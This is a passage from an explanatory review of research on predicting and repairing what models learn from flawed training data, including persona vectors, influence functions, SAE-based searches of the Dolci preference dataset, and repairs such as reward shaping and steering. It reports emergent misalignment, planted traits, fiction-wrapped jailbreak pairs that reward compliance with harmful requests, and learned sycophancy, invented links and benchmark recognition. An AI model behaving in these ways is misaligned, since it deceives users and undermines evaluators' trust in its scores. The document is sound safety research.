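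No search can rule out every shortcut. Alavi notes that two causal explanations can fit the same training data perfectly but differ on every group in which a shortcut misleads.

The developer should repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks trained on easy cues end up more alike than networks trained on hard ones. A successful repair often pushes a model from an easy cue to a harder one, so results may vary more after the repair than before. In Alavi's three runs with generated edits on UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%. The developer should report each group's accuracy for every run, since an average can hide a run in which the model moved to another shortcut.

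Finally, if the repair deleted data, train a control model after deleting equally many random examples from each class. The amount of data can itself change which cue a network learns. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as compression. A rule's total cost is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the bits needed to correct its predictions on each example:

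total cost = cost of the rule + number of examples × correction cost per example

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.3 bits per example, while the core feature takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 per example. With 6,000 examples, the shortcut totals 1,900 bits and the core feature 1,600, so an ideal compressor would use the core feature. With 3,000, the totals are 1,000 and 1,300, so deleting half the data at random would make the compressor switch to the shortcut. Deleting data can also have the opposite effect, because a complicated shortcut may no longer save enough bits on a smaller dataset to offset its longer description. Marty and colleagues found that real networks switched cues in much the way this theory predicts, on images of digits with added colours and watermarks.

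Repairs that edit images need the same sort of control. On Waterbirds with a watermark, Alavi applied as many edits as PEEL but chose them at random from the same library. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% with no repair, 76.3% with random edits and 98.2% with PEEL. Random edits therefore achieved about a third of PEEL's improvement without any knowledge of which cues the model used.

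## Predicting what a language model will learn from its post-training data

Because a classifier chooses among a few fixed answers and a shortcut predicts one of them, a developer can sort the examples into groups and count the mistakes in each. A language model writes free text, and a flaw in its data might lead it to invent links, flatter people or comply with dangerous requests. The developer has no list of classes to help decide which of these behaviors to measure.

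Post-training datasets are also too large to read. Dolci, the open post-training data for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, includes about 260,000 preference pairs. Reading them at one minute per pair would take one person more than two years of full-time work. A faulty subset might make up 0.1% of the pairs, or 260, and its effects may appear only on prompts that no test covers.

Researchers therefore use a model's activations to search the data. If developers already suspect that the model will learn a particular behaviour, they look for the examples that teach it. Otherwise, they first have to find out what the dataset rewards.

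### Ranking examples by a known behaviour

Suppose a developer worries that fine-tuning will make a model sycophantic. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) represent such a trait by a concept direction *v*, the average activations of responses that show the trait minus the average of responses that don't. They then compare each training response with the one the model would already give:

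projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the training response, *y′* is the model's own response to the same prompt, and *a* stands for the activations at one layer. A positive value means the training response shows more of the trait than the model's own.

Suppose one training response scores 7 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own response to that prompt scores 6.5. A second training response scores 5, and the model's own response scores 1. The first training response is more sycophantic, but the model already behaves much like it, so the second should change the model more. By this measure, the difference is 0.5 for the first and 4 for the second. The Vector Filter, a score that takes less compute, leaves out the model's own response and uses only v · a(x, y). It would rank the first example higher, with 7 against 5.

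A developer can compute both scores before training. However, the scores measure what a response looks like to the model, and training on it can have effects that its appearance doesn't suggest.

### Estimating the effect of training on an example

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, estimate those effects with influence functions, a technique from statistics. An influence function estimates how a trained model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

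influence of example z = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and training on the example moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the gradient over the whole training set changes as the parameters move, and multiplying by its inverse adjusts this movement to account for that change. φ is the behaviour of interest, and ∇φ measures how much it changes with each parameter.

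φ is normally the model's loss on one test response, but a response contains much besides the behaviour being studied. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a dataset of extreme opinions and examined a response that encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. They grouped the training data by SAE features to see which kinds had the most influence. With ordinary influence functions, the top features concerned legal terms, tax relief and food.

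Concept Influence replaces the loss with the response's score along a concept direction, φ = v · a(x_test). In one illustrative response, with a direction for "evil", the top features concerned historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. This example shows why the choice of φ matters.

### Why projection difference approximates Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues show that the simpler score follows from the more expensive one after several approximations:

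1. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how each activation responds to each parameter, and let *g* be the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇L(z) = Jᵀg, with *J* computed on the training example. In the same way, ∇φ = Jᵀv, with *J* computed on the test response.
2. Treat *H* as the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. The influence becomes −v · Mg, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ.
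3. Treat *M* as the identity matrix too. This leaves −v · g.
4. The vector −g points towards activations that would make the training response likelier. Approximate it by the difference between the activations of the training response and those of the model's own response. The result is proportional to the projection difference.

(The paper omits the minus sign in the middle steps, but the last step comes out backwards without it.)

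The third step probably matters most. *M* describes how a change learned from the training example carries over to the test response, so it depends on both. Setting *M* to the identity assumes that the change carries over intact, which is more plausible when the two texts are alike. The fourth step is a rough argument rather than a proof.

The methods are also useful at different stages of training. Kowal and colleagues took the test responses for Concept Influence from the fine-tuned model, choosing those that showed the trait most strongly. Concept Influence can therefore trace a behaviour to its source after a first training run, whereas the projection scores need only the starting model.

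### Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining

The main tests used emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on flawed examples from one narrow field starts to misbehave in others. The four datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and flawed school maths, and half the examples in each were sound. Kowal and colleagues ranked all the examples, removed those at the top or the bottom, retrained the model and had a language model rate the retrained model's responses for a trait from 0 to 100.

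Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only those examples increased it, and training on the top 10% to 20% could make the model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave a score near 1, and a selected subset gave a score about ten times as high.

For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful text openly resembles the trait. They did much worse on flawed maths, where the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to identify the flawed examples and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. In one example, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the flawed answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, giving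 a total of 144 instead of 72. Nothing in that text is malicious, so projecting it onto a direction for evil reveals little. This fits the weakness of the third step, since bad arithmetic and advice about revenge have little in common on the surface.

No method was best in every case. For sycophancy in the same model, projection difference was best on opinions and medical advice. The researchers suggest that the model was already somewhat sycophantic, so subtracting its own responses helped. In a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the methods that used a concept direction beat ordinary influence functions on both traits, and Vector Filter, which takes little compute, did well.

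The measured times differ by a factor of 20. The last column extrapolates them to a dataset the size of Dolci, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

| Method | What it needs besides the concept direction | 1,000 examples | 260,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | Nothing | 57 seconds | 4 hours |
| Projection difference | The model's own response to each prompt | 142 seconds | 10 hours |
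| Concept Influence | A fine-tuned model, its gradients and the inverse Hessian | 1,170 seconds | 3.5 days |

The figure for Concept Influence leaves out the work of computing the inverse Hessian, which also takes a lot of memory.

### A test on ordinary conversations

Kowal and colleagues also filtered OASST1, a collection of more than 10,000 branching conversations that people wrote to train assistants. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part and measured the model's harmfulness and its ability to follow instructions over several turns.

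| Training data | Harm score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.5 | 38 |
| All of it | 2.3 | 67 |
| The safest 5% by the Vector Filter | 0.8 | 67 |

The method that used the least compute gave the best result. A simple projection should work on this sort of data because toxic messages openly resemble the trait. However, the harm scores are all low on a scale of 100, and they generally rose with the amount of training data, so part of the reduction may come from training on less data, whatever its content.

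A ranking also doesn't show whether the dataset as a whole will teach the behaviour, because some example always ranks first, even when the data pushes the model away from the behaviour overall. Once a developer has named a behaviour, a ranking can help them decide which data to remove, but it doesn't show which behaviours to worry about.

### Looking for behaviours that nobody has named

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, search a preference dataset without naming a behaviour first. Their reasoning begins with a standard result. If training maximises a reward while penalising departures from the starting model, the best possible model satisfies

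new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and one earns 1 more point of reward because it contains a table. With β = 0.5, that answer ends up e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. If the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, each concept multiplies the probability by its own factor. Concepts that are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones should therefore become more common in the model's output.

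The argument only supplies hypotheses to test, because it assumes that the concepts are independent and real training doesn't reach the ideal solution. To generate these hypotheses, the researchers took Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning on Dolci but before DPO. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on its activations, ran the preference pairs through the model, and recorded which features fired on each prompt and response. (The paper's main text and appendix differ on which layer and texts they used for the SAE.) They analysed these records in two ways.

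### Starting from the responses

The *feature-conditioned* pipeline takes a concept that occurs in responses and finds the parts of the dataset where the labels favour or penalise it.

1. **Group the features.** Put features that tend to fire in the same texts into one cluster. This partly undoes the tendency of SAEs to split one concept among many narrow features. It gave 814 clusters.
2. **Group the pairs by topic.** For each pair, add up how often each cluster fires in the two responses together, then group pairs with similar totals. After setting aside the 5% of pairs with the least activity, the researchers formed 512 groups, with a median size of 401 pairs.
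3. **Score every pair on every cluster.** A feature counts as +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the chosen response's tokens but not of the rejected one's, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the cluster's features.
4. **Compare inside with outside.** Subtract the average score of all the pairs outside a group from the average score inside it.
5. **Check both halves of the data.** Repeat the comparison on the even-numbered and the odd-numbered rows. Keep the result only if it has the same sign in both, and rank the survivors by the smaller of the two effects.

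In the second step, the researchers deliberately grouped pairs without regard to which response won. Suppose many pairs concern violence, and the refusal won in some and lost in others. Grouping pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses would have separated the pairs where the refusal won from those where it lost. The fourth step would then have found a difference that the grouping itself had created.

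Suppose the refusal cluster scores −0.30 on average in a group of dangerous requests and +0.05 in the rest of the dataset. The effect is −0.35, so the labels in this group teach the model to refuse less. Comparing the group with the rest of the data rather than with zero corrects for general differences such as length. More features cross the firing threshold in longer responses, so if chosen responses tend to be longer, almost every cluster would appear favoured when compared with zero.

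The split-half check is weak by itself because there are about 417,000 combinations of a group and a cluster, and one with no real effect still has roughly an even chance of showing the same sign in both halves. Ranking combinations by the smaller of their two effects helps more. But if a hundred near-identical pairs came from one template, about half would fall in each half of the data, and an accidental feature of that template would appear in both.

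### Starting from the prompts

Suppose chosen responses contain more refusals than rejected ones. That is good if the refusals respond to requests for weapons and bad if they respond to requests for ordinary advice. The *prompt-conditioned* pipeline separates such cases:

1. Record which features fire on each prompt. For each feature, also record its activation on the chosen response minus its activation on the rejected one.
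2. Cluster the prompt features that tend to fire on the same prompts. Separately, cluster the response features whose differences tend to rise and fall together.
3. For each prompt cluster, select the pairs whose prompts express it most strongly.
4. Compare the average difference on each response cluster in the selected pairs with the average in all the others, and rank the results.

A typical result would be that chosen responses contain more links than rejected ones when the prompt asks for help with a sensitive problem. This pipeline has no split-half check, although the check is more important here than in the other pipeline because this one's prompt clusters often cover only about 0.1% of the data.

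In both pipelines, a language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a short description. The descriptions help people browse the results and don't affect the statistics.

### How well the predictions matched the trained model

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model on the pairs with DPO. They sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after training, and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. R², the share of the variation in the actual changes that the predictions account for, was 0.9 for the feature-conditioned pipeline and 0.58 for the prompt-conditioned one. They had expected a lower R² for the second, because a few hundred pairs may not noticeably change a model.

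An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast made before training, but the test conditions were favourable. The prompts came from the dataset itself, so the result doesn't show how well the method predicts behaviour on other prompts. The researchers also used the same SAE to make the predictions and to measure the outcome. The SAE accounted for 83% of the variance in activations on the preference data, so both the predictions and the measurements left out anything in the remaining 17%.

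A few broad changes could also produce a high R². If DPO makes responses longer, more heavily formatted and less likely to be refusals, many clusters will move together, and predicting those trends will account for most of the variation. This problem arose in an attempt to predict how training would reorder 265 values expressed by language models. The predictions were usually better than chance, but many values rose and fell with the model's general tendency to refuse.

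The same experiments revealed a flaw in comparing only chosen and rejected responses. DPO on one harmlessness dataset made an Olmo 3 model less safe, even though the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. Both were much less safe than the model's own responses. Projection difference could have revealed this problem because it includes the model's own response, which both of Bhalla and colleagues' pipelines leave out.

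As a different kind of check, the researchers altered about 5% of the training data so that the responses mentioned goblins, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. According to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's post about the research, the pipeline identified the problem. This was an easy case, because goblins are distinctive and the altered share was about 50 times as large as a typical prompt cluster.

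### What turned up in Dolci

The feature-conditioned pipeline produced the most serious finding. Dolci contains pairs in which the prompt wraps a harmful request in fiction, the chosen response complies and the rejected response refuses. After DPO, the model refused fewer harmful requests on standard tests. The same happened to two Olmo models and to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Tulu 3, an earlier dataset from the same institute. DPO also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, so the overall drop in refusals was partly an improvement.

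The prompt-conditioned pipeline led the researchers to four narrower behaviours, all of which increased after DPO:

- **Flattery about physics.** The model praised people who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Its scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed this.
- **Invented links.** On sensitive topics, the model added more links to outside resources. When the researchers checked, almost none of the links were real.
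- **Recognising benchmarks.** The model got better at naming the benchmark that a question came from, which makes its scores on those benchmarks harder to trust.
- **Strange fan fiction.** One cluster contained requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The chosen responses told the story in detail, and the rejected ones politely declined.

Probably no one would have written a test for the last of these in advance, which is the best argument for this kind of search. The evidence that each behaviour increased is weaker than the evidence on harmful requests. For the physics and fan-fiction prompts, the researchers wrote new prompts based on the cluster and had a language model score the responses.

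The links are the clearest shortcut in the list. A good answer about a sensitive topic may include links, but links don't make an answer good, and the model learned to produce them without the substance. The fictional jailbreaks are a different problem, because their labels reward the harmful behaviour itself. Both appear in the same ranking because the pipelines measure only what separates chosen responses from rejected ones. As with the chest drains, a person has to decide which differences are legitimate. Knowing about a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that it can be removed. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress all four narrow behaviours during training and got a statistically reliable reduction only for the links.

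### Other ways to read a dataset

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference labels themselves, separating the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If the two responses in every pair have the same tone, for example, the dataset cannot show whether people care about tone. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, describes applying an SAE to text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning) and selecting the features that predicted which response won. In six datasets, just 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the preference signal.

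These results support the concern about refusals. People who voted on LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss of general performance. They used a different dataset and a different kind of SAE, so the pattern in Dolci is unlikely to be specific to one pipeline. But the handful of concepts that explain most votes would not include the fish stories, and finding those requires looking at small parts of a dataset separately.

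Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run all kinds of text through a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and an SAE trained on it. They record each feature's highest activation in each document, which lets them find features that are more common in one dataset than in another, or pairs of features that occur together unusually often. To find surprising pairs, they discard those whose descriptions are similar, such as "dog" and "pet".

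One test mixed 10 texts with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, into 990 ordinary documents. The SAE method recovered the correlations. A language model that read the same documents found them in only some of ten attempts, depending on the order of the texts. For comparing datasets, using language models alone cost 2 to 8 times as much as the SAE method and tended to find smaller differences.

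Jiang and colleagues also searched the post-training data of Tulu 3 and found that maths prompts in a particular format were associated with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned this association, a typical shortcut, and produced the phrase when given prompts in that format. The researchers found the shortcut by using a different model to read the data.

Goodfire argues for analyzing a dataset with the features of the model that will be trained on it. It says that an embedding mixes everything about a text into one vector and that a language model reading the data has to guess what training will teach, whereas the model's own features measure this directly. This is too strong, because the features describe the data before training, and the effect of training still has to be predicted. The evidence on which method predicts better is also mixed. In the experiments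 on values, text embeddings predicted the effects of SFT better than activations did, while activations were better for DPO. Activations also gave some indication that training on buggy code would weaken safety-related values, which embeddings missed, presumably because the examples looked like ordinary programming.

Features can help select useful data as well as find flaws. In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on examples that strongly activated task-related features. This worked better than training on the full dataset in all nine of their settings, though by only 0.2% to 3.4% in eight of them.

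### How far to trust SAE features

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, lists several reasons for caution, some of which matter more than others when the aim is to analyze a dataset.

SAE features don't correspond neatly to concepts. An SAE can split a concept among many features, and a specialised feature can replace a broader one on some inputs. For example, a refusal feature might not activate on refusals about medicine because a medical feature activates instead. Bhalla and colleagues' clusters help with splitting, but an inactive feature still doesn't prove that a concept is absent, so a search that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

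An SAE trained a second time may learn somewhat different features, so two developers could get different lists of suspect features from the same data. A sensible precaution would be to run the search with two SAEs and start with the features that appear in both lists, though people may still misinterpret those features.

Descriptions can also be plausible and wrong. A language model usually writes one after seeing a few texts that activate the feature, and the same description may fit unrelated features equally well. A better test is to use the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, including texts that nearly fit the description. Descriptions from dataset reading are easier to check, because anyone who doubts a label such as "physics sycophancy" can read the pairs in that cluster. Jiang and colleagues had a language model check every response for each difference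 that their method proposed.

The survey also describes experiments in which SAEs trained on models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models, in several settings, so such scores don't establish that a feature reflects something the model has learned to compute. This weakens Goodfire's argument for using the model's own features. It matters less for the search as a whole, because a feature that only detects links in text is enough to reveal that chosen responses contain more of them.

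Simpler methods often match or beat SAEs when the target is known. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a comparison on controlling which language a model writes in, where a difference between average activations scored 84.5 and the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe to predict a known property, and they see a better case for SAEs when a large, reusable vocabulary of features helps people discover things. Among the data methods, the projection scores and Concept Influence suit known targets because they need only a concept direction, while the obvious use for an SAE is to find behaviours that nobody has named.

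Errors also do more harm in some uses than in others. Deleting the wrong feature with SHIFT makes a classifier worse, while a false alarm in a dataset search means somebody spends a few minutes reading harmless examples. SAEs with serious faults can therefore still be useful for generating hypotheses, if developers confirm each hypothesis by reading the data and measuring the behaviour before and after training.

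Another reason to want confirmation is that the R² of 0.9 comes from a group with a product to promote. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a platform it markets to companies that train models, and Goodfire's post lists the researchers behind *Anatomy of Post-Training*. Jiang and colleagues used SAEs that Goodfire supplied, although the lead authors work at universities. Matthew Kowal, the first author of *Concept Influence*, wrote that paper at the research organisation FAR.AI and is also an author of *Anatomy of Post-Training*.

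Some of the findings have outside support. A study that tracked expressed values through each stage of Olmo 3's training also found that the model became less safe after DPO. Goodfire has published its explorer for Dolci, so anyone can read the suspicious clusters. Outsiders would have to repeat the predictions and the training run to check the R², preferably with a second dataset and prompts from another source.

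## Changing what a language model learns from flawed data

A developer who finds a fault in a preference dataset can delete the faulty pairs or swap their labels, but those pairs often teach something useful too. For example, an answer may be preferred because it is correct and also happen to contain six emojis. Bhalla and colleagues tested several repairs that try to keep the useful lesson and remove the unwanted one. They argue that all these repairs rest on one idea, which they call explaining away.

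The term comes from reasoning about causes. Wet grass is a reason to think it rained, but a much weaker one once we learn that someone left the sprinkler on. Similarly, if the chosen responses in a dataset are full of emojis, training on them normally makes the model use more, but if something else already accounts for the emojis during training, the model itself doesn't need to change as much.

### Removing one term from a sum

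In the ideal solution described earlier, each rewarded concept multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log new probability = log old probability + (accuracy + politeness + tables + ...) / β + constant

Each word in the brackets stands for the reward that a response earns from that concept. A repair is meant to cancel one of these terms without changing the others. In the earlier example, the reward for a table made an answer with a table about 7.4 times as likely as one without. If a repair cancels that reward, the factor becomes 1, and including a table no longer affects how likely the answer is.

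This works only if the developer can measure the unwanted concept separately from the qualities it wants to reward. If answers with tables also tend to be more accurate, a detector for tables may partly detect accuracy, and subtracting its score would then remove some of the reward for accuracy. Projection had the same weakness in image classifiers when the estimated watermark direction contained some of the core feature.

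The repairs differ in where they intervene: in the dataset, the reward, the activations or the prompt.

### Filtering examples or tokens

Example filtering removes whole preference pairs. For instance, to stop a model from learning to comply with harmful requests, a developer can score both responses in each pair for refusal and drop the pairs where a compliant answer was preferred to a strong refusal.

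Token filtering keeps the pair but leaves out the words or symbols that a detector flags. The model can then still learn from the rest of a correct answer that contains emojis. This method suits concepts that occupy short stretches of text. Overconfidence is harder to filter this way because it can affect the wording of a whole response.

Filtering can only remove information, so at best the model learns nothing about the concept from this dataset and keeps whatever tendency it had before.

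### Reward shaping

Reward shaping leaves the data intact and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r' = r − k × s

Here *r* is the original reward, *s* is a detector's score for the unwanted concept, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty. The score can come from a probe, a concept direction or an SAE feature. Suppose k = 0.5 and the concept is flattery:

| Response | Reward r | Flattery s | Shaped reward r' |
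|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.40 |

Response A scores higher under the original reward, and B scores higher under the shaped one. The preference flips once *k* exceeds about 0.38, so with *k* = 0.2, A would still win by 1.70 to 1.46. If both responses were equally flattering, the penalty would lower both scores equally and no value of *k* could change their order. A negative *k* rewards the concept, so the same method can strengthen a behaviour the developer wants.

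DPO has no separate reward, so Bhalla and colleagues put the correction into the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × margin + k × (s of chosen − s of rejected))

The margin measures how far training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The correction has a plus sign because it represents the part of the preference that the concept already accounts for, so the margin doesn't have to account for it.

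Each pair's influence on the model is proportional to σ(−*x*), where *x* is the whole expression inside the outer brackets. The margin is 0 at the start of training, so without shaping this factor is 0.5 for every pair. With shaping and k = 1, it is 0.12 for a pair whose chosen response scores 2 points higher for flattery, and 0.88 for a pair whose rejected response scores 2 points higher. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs in which flattery does not explain the choice.

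### Steering during training

*Steering* means adding a concept direction to a model's activations, or subtracting one. Researchers often steer a finished model towards a trait to see how its behaviour changes. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues tested preventative steering, in which developers steer a model towards an unwanted trait while it trains on flawed data, then stop when training ends.

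Steering a model toward a flaw during training follows the same logic as the other repairs, although it seems counterintuitive. Suppose a model's activations have a value of 1 along a direction for sycophancy, and fitting the flawed responses requires a value of 4. Ordinary training would change the model's parameters until they produced 4. If steering adds 3, the value is already 4, so the parameters don't need to change. When the developer removes the steering, the value returns to 1.

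Stronger steering should have a larger effect. If it adds 5, the value is 6, and training has to lower it by 2 to fit the data. When the steering is removed, the model is at −1, less sycophantic than before training. Real training is not this simple, but the example explains some results later in this section.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, deletes a concept from the model's activations during training instead of adding more of it, so the model has to fit the data without using that concept. The deletion resembles P-ClArC's projection, except that the developer turns it off after training.

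In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested CAFT when training models on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. The training shifted the models' activations even on unrelated text, in a way that revealed the subject, and CAFT did little to prevent this. One of CAFT's inventors helped with the test, so careless implementation probably doesn't explain the result. However, a trace of the training subject isn't the same as a bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show that CAFT would fail to prevent sycophancy.

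### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts telling the model to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. To reduce emojis, for example, Bhalla and colleagues told the model to use them liberally whenever either response in a pair contained one. The instruction already makes an answer full of emojis likely, so training doesn't have to increase the model's general tendency to use them.

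The method doesn't require access to activations, but the developer must be able to describe the behaviour in words. The instruction must also make the behaviour much more likely, or training can still teach the model much of it.

### Traits planted in 5% of the data

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the repairs on faults they had created themselves. They used a language model to plant traits in Dolci, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the altered data. The traits included the goblins mentioned earlier, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding a position on contested questions.

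For each trait, the language model rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses and wrote new preference pairs for about 5% of the DPO prompts. In every new pair, the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The SFT data had to change because DPO struggles to teach a behaviour that a model almost never shows beforehand.

The researchers then applied token filtering, reward shaping, preventative steering or inoculation prompting during DPO. All four methods substantially reduced the traits compared with DPO without them, although the size of the reduction varied by trait and method. Token filtering was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole response.

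The experiment shows that the repairs can work when the fault is known and easy to isolate. The trait was the main systematic difference within each new pair, so it was nearly independent of everything else the labels rewarded. The researchers also knew which traits to look for, so they could generate examples with and without each one. The resulting detectors separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.97.

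### Repairing one formatting habit changes the others

Real habits overlap more. DPO on Dolci makes Llama-3.1-8B use more bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. A text search can count all five, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement. Bhalla and colleagues repaired one habit at a time and measured all five. On their scale, 0% is the rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is the rate before DPO.

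Token filtering and reward shaping generally came closest to restoring the earlier rates, with little loss of accuracy on reasoning and maths tests. But most methods also had strong *off-target effects*, changing behaviours they were not meant to change. A linear probe trained to detect one habit seemed to respond to heavy formatting in general, so filtering with it reduced other habits too.

Some of this may reflect poor detectors, since a repair is unlikely to be more precise than the detector it relies on. The linear probe for tables had an F1 score of only 0.60 on new text, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. An attention probe, which also uses the preceding text, scored almost 1.00.

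SAE features had smaller off-target effects, probably because SAEs split broad concepts into narrow ones. This splitting also made gender hard to remove from the biography classifiers, and it may explain why SAE features reduced the habits less. The researchers used a single feature for each habit, but an SAE might use different features for bold type in Markdown and in LaTeX.

In UrbanCars, repairing one shortcut made networks do worse when the other shortcut was misleading. The formatting habits instead became less common together, because the repairs acted on something the habits shared. This helps a developer who wants plainer answers, but one who wants to remove emojis and keep tables would need a more selective detector.

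### Safeguards in four models

The most serious fault in Dolci was that some of its labels favoured complying with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues applied filtering, reward shaping and steering to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the largest on Tulu 3, which had the same problem. They left out inoculation prompting because they couldn't get consistent improvements with it.

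The researchers computed a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. They used this direction to score every response before DPO began. Filtering removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected response scored highest for refusal relative to the chosen one. Reward shaping used a negative *k*, so it rewarded refusals as well as counteracting the fault.

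In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful responses on safety tests, where lower is better. The second is the percentage of harmless requests the model complied with, where higher is better.

| Training | Llama 8B | Olmo 7B | Olmo 32B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7 / 88.8 | 12.0 / 89.6 | 9.0 / 90.0 | 7.4 / 88.4 |
| DPO, no repair | 21.7 / 98.8 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 14.3 / 100.0 | 19.7 / 97.6 |
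| Steering chosen responses | 5.9 / 82.0 | 9.4 / 91.6 | 11.6 / 99.6 | 17.9 / 98.4 |
| Filtering | 15.6 / 96.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 |
| Reward shaping | 4.0 / 84.4 | 1.4 / 80.4 | 3.4 / 96.4 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

Reward shaping produced the lowest rate of harmful responses in all four models. Each rate was well below the model's rate before DPO, which shows that reward shaping can strengthen a behaviour as well as block a fault. General accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary DPO.

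But it also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Compliance with these fell by 12 to 18 points in three of the models, to below the level before DPO. Filtering left more harmful responses but lowered compliance by only 2 to 5 points. In Olmo 32B, filtering cut harmful responses from 14.3% to 5.1%, and the model still complied with 97.6% of harmless requests. A developer who cares about both safety and compliance with harmless requests might reasonably prefer filtering, or try reward shaping with a smaller penalty. Goodfire says training on the repaired data improves both safety and performance, which is fair if performance means benchmark scores but leaves out the extra refusals.

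The table also makes the repairs look slightly better than they are, especially in the two smallest models. For those, the researchers tried 12 steering settings, 3 filtering settings and 4 reward-shaping settings, and reported the best result for each method. They tried only one setting per method on Olmo 32B.

Steering was the least dependable method. In the version shown in the table, the researchers steered the model away from refusal while it processed chosen responses, so that it would have to learn a stronger tendency to refuse to compensate. This worked well in Llama 8B and barely at all in Llama 70B. It also made the refusal direction less effective for steering the trained models towards compliance. Computing a new direction from the trained model only partly solved this problem. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the models learned to bypass the intervention during training.

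A second version steered the model on the rejected refusals instead. (The paper's text describes this steering as positive, but its table of settings lists a negative strength, which fits the explanation better.) Steering away from refusal already makes a rejected refusal unlikely, so DPO trains the model less strongly against refusing. In Llama 70B, this cut harmful responses to 8.8%, compared with 17.9% for the first version, and the model complied with 98.8% of harmless requests. Filtering and reward shaping still produced fewer harmful responses.

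### Behaviours that depend on the prompt

The four narrow behaviours the search found in Dolci were much harder to repair. Bhalla and colleagues tested each with 100 prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the best repair for each, and lower numbers are better.

| Behaviour | Before DPO | DPO | Best repair | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the benchmark a question describes | 8% | 25% | 23% | Reward shaping |
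| Strange fan fiction (rating from 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | Keyword filter |
| Invented links (total) | 37 | 412 | 354 | Filtering pairs with links |
| Praise for nonsense physics (rating from 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | Reward shaping |

Only the fall in invented links was statistically reliable. The filter dropped 9,732 pairs whose chosen responses contained links, nearly 4% of the dataset. This reversed only about 15% of the increase during DPO, and the model still invented almost ten times as many links as it had before. Reward shaping had an even smaller effect. Goodfire expects that developers will need other methods, such as rewriting the faulty data.

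The repair for physics flattery undid more of the increase, about 44%, but the result was not statistically reliable. The researchers think such behaviours are hard to isolate because each combines several concepts. Flattery about physics involves flattery, physics and a general eagerness to engage with the user, and a penalty on any one of these would affect many other conversations.

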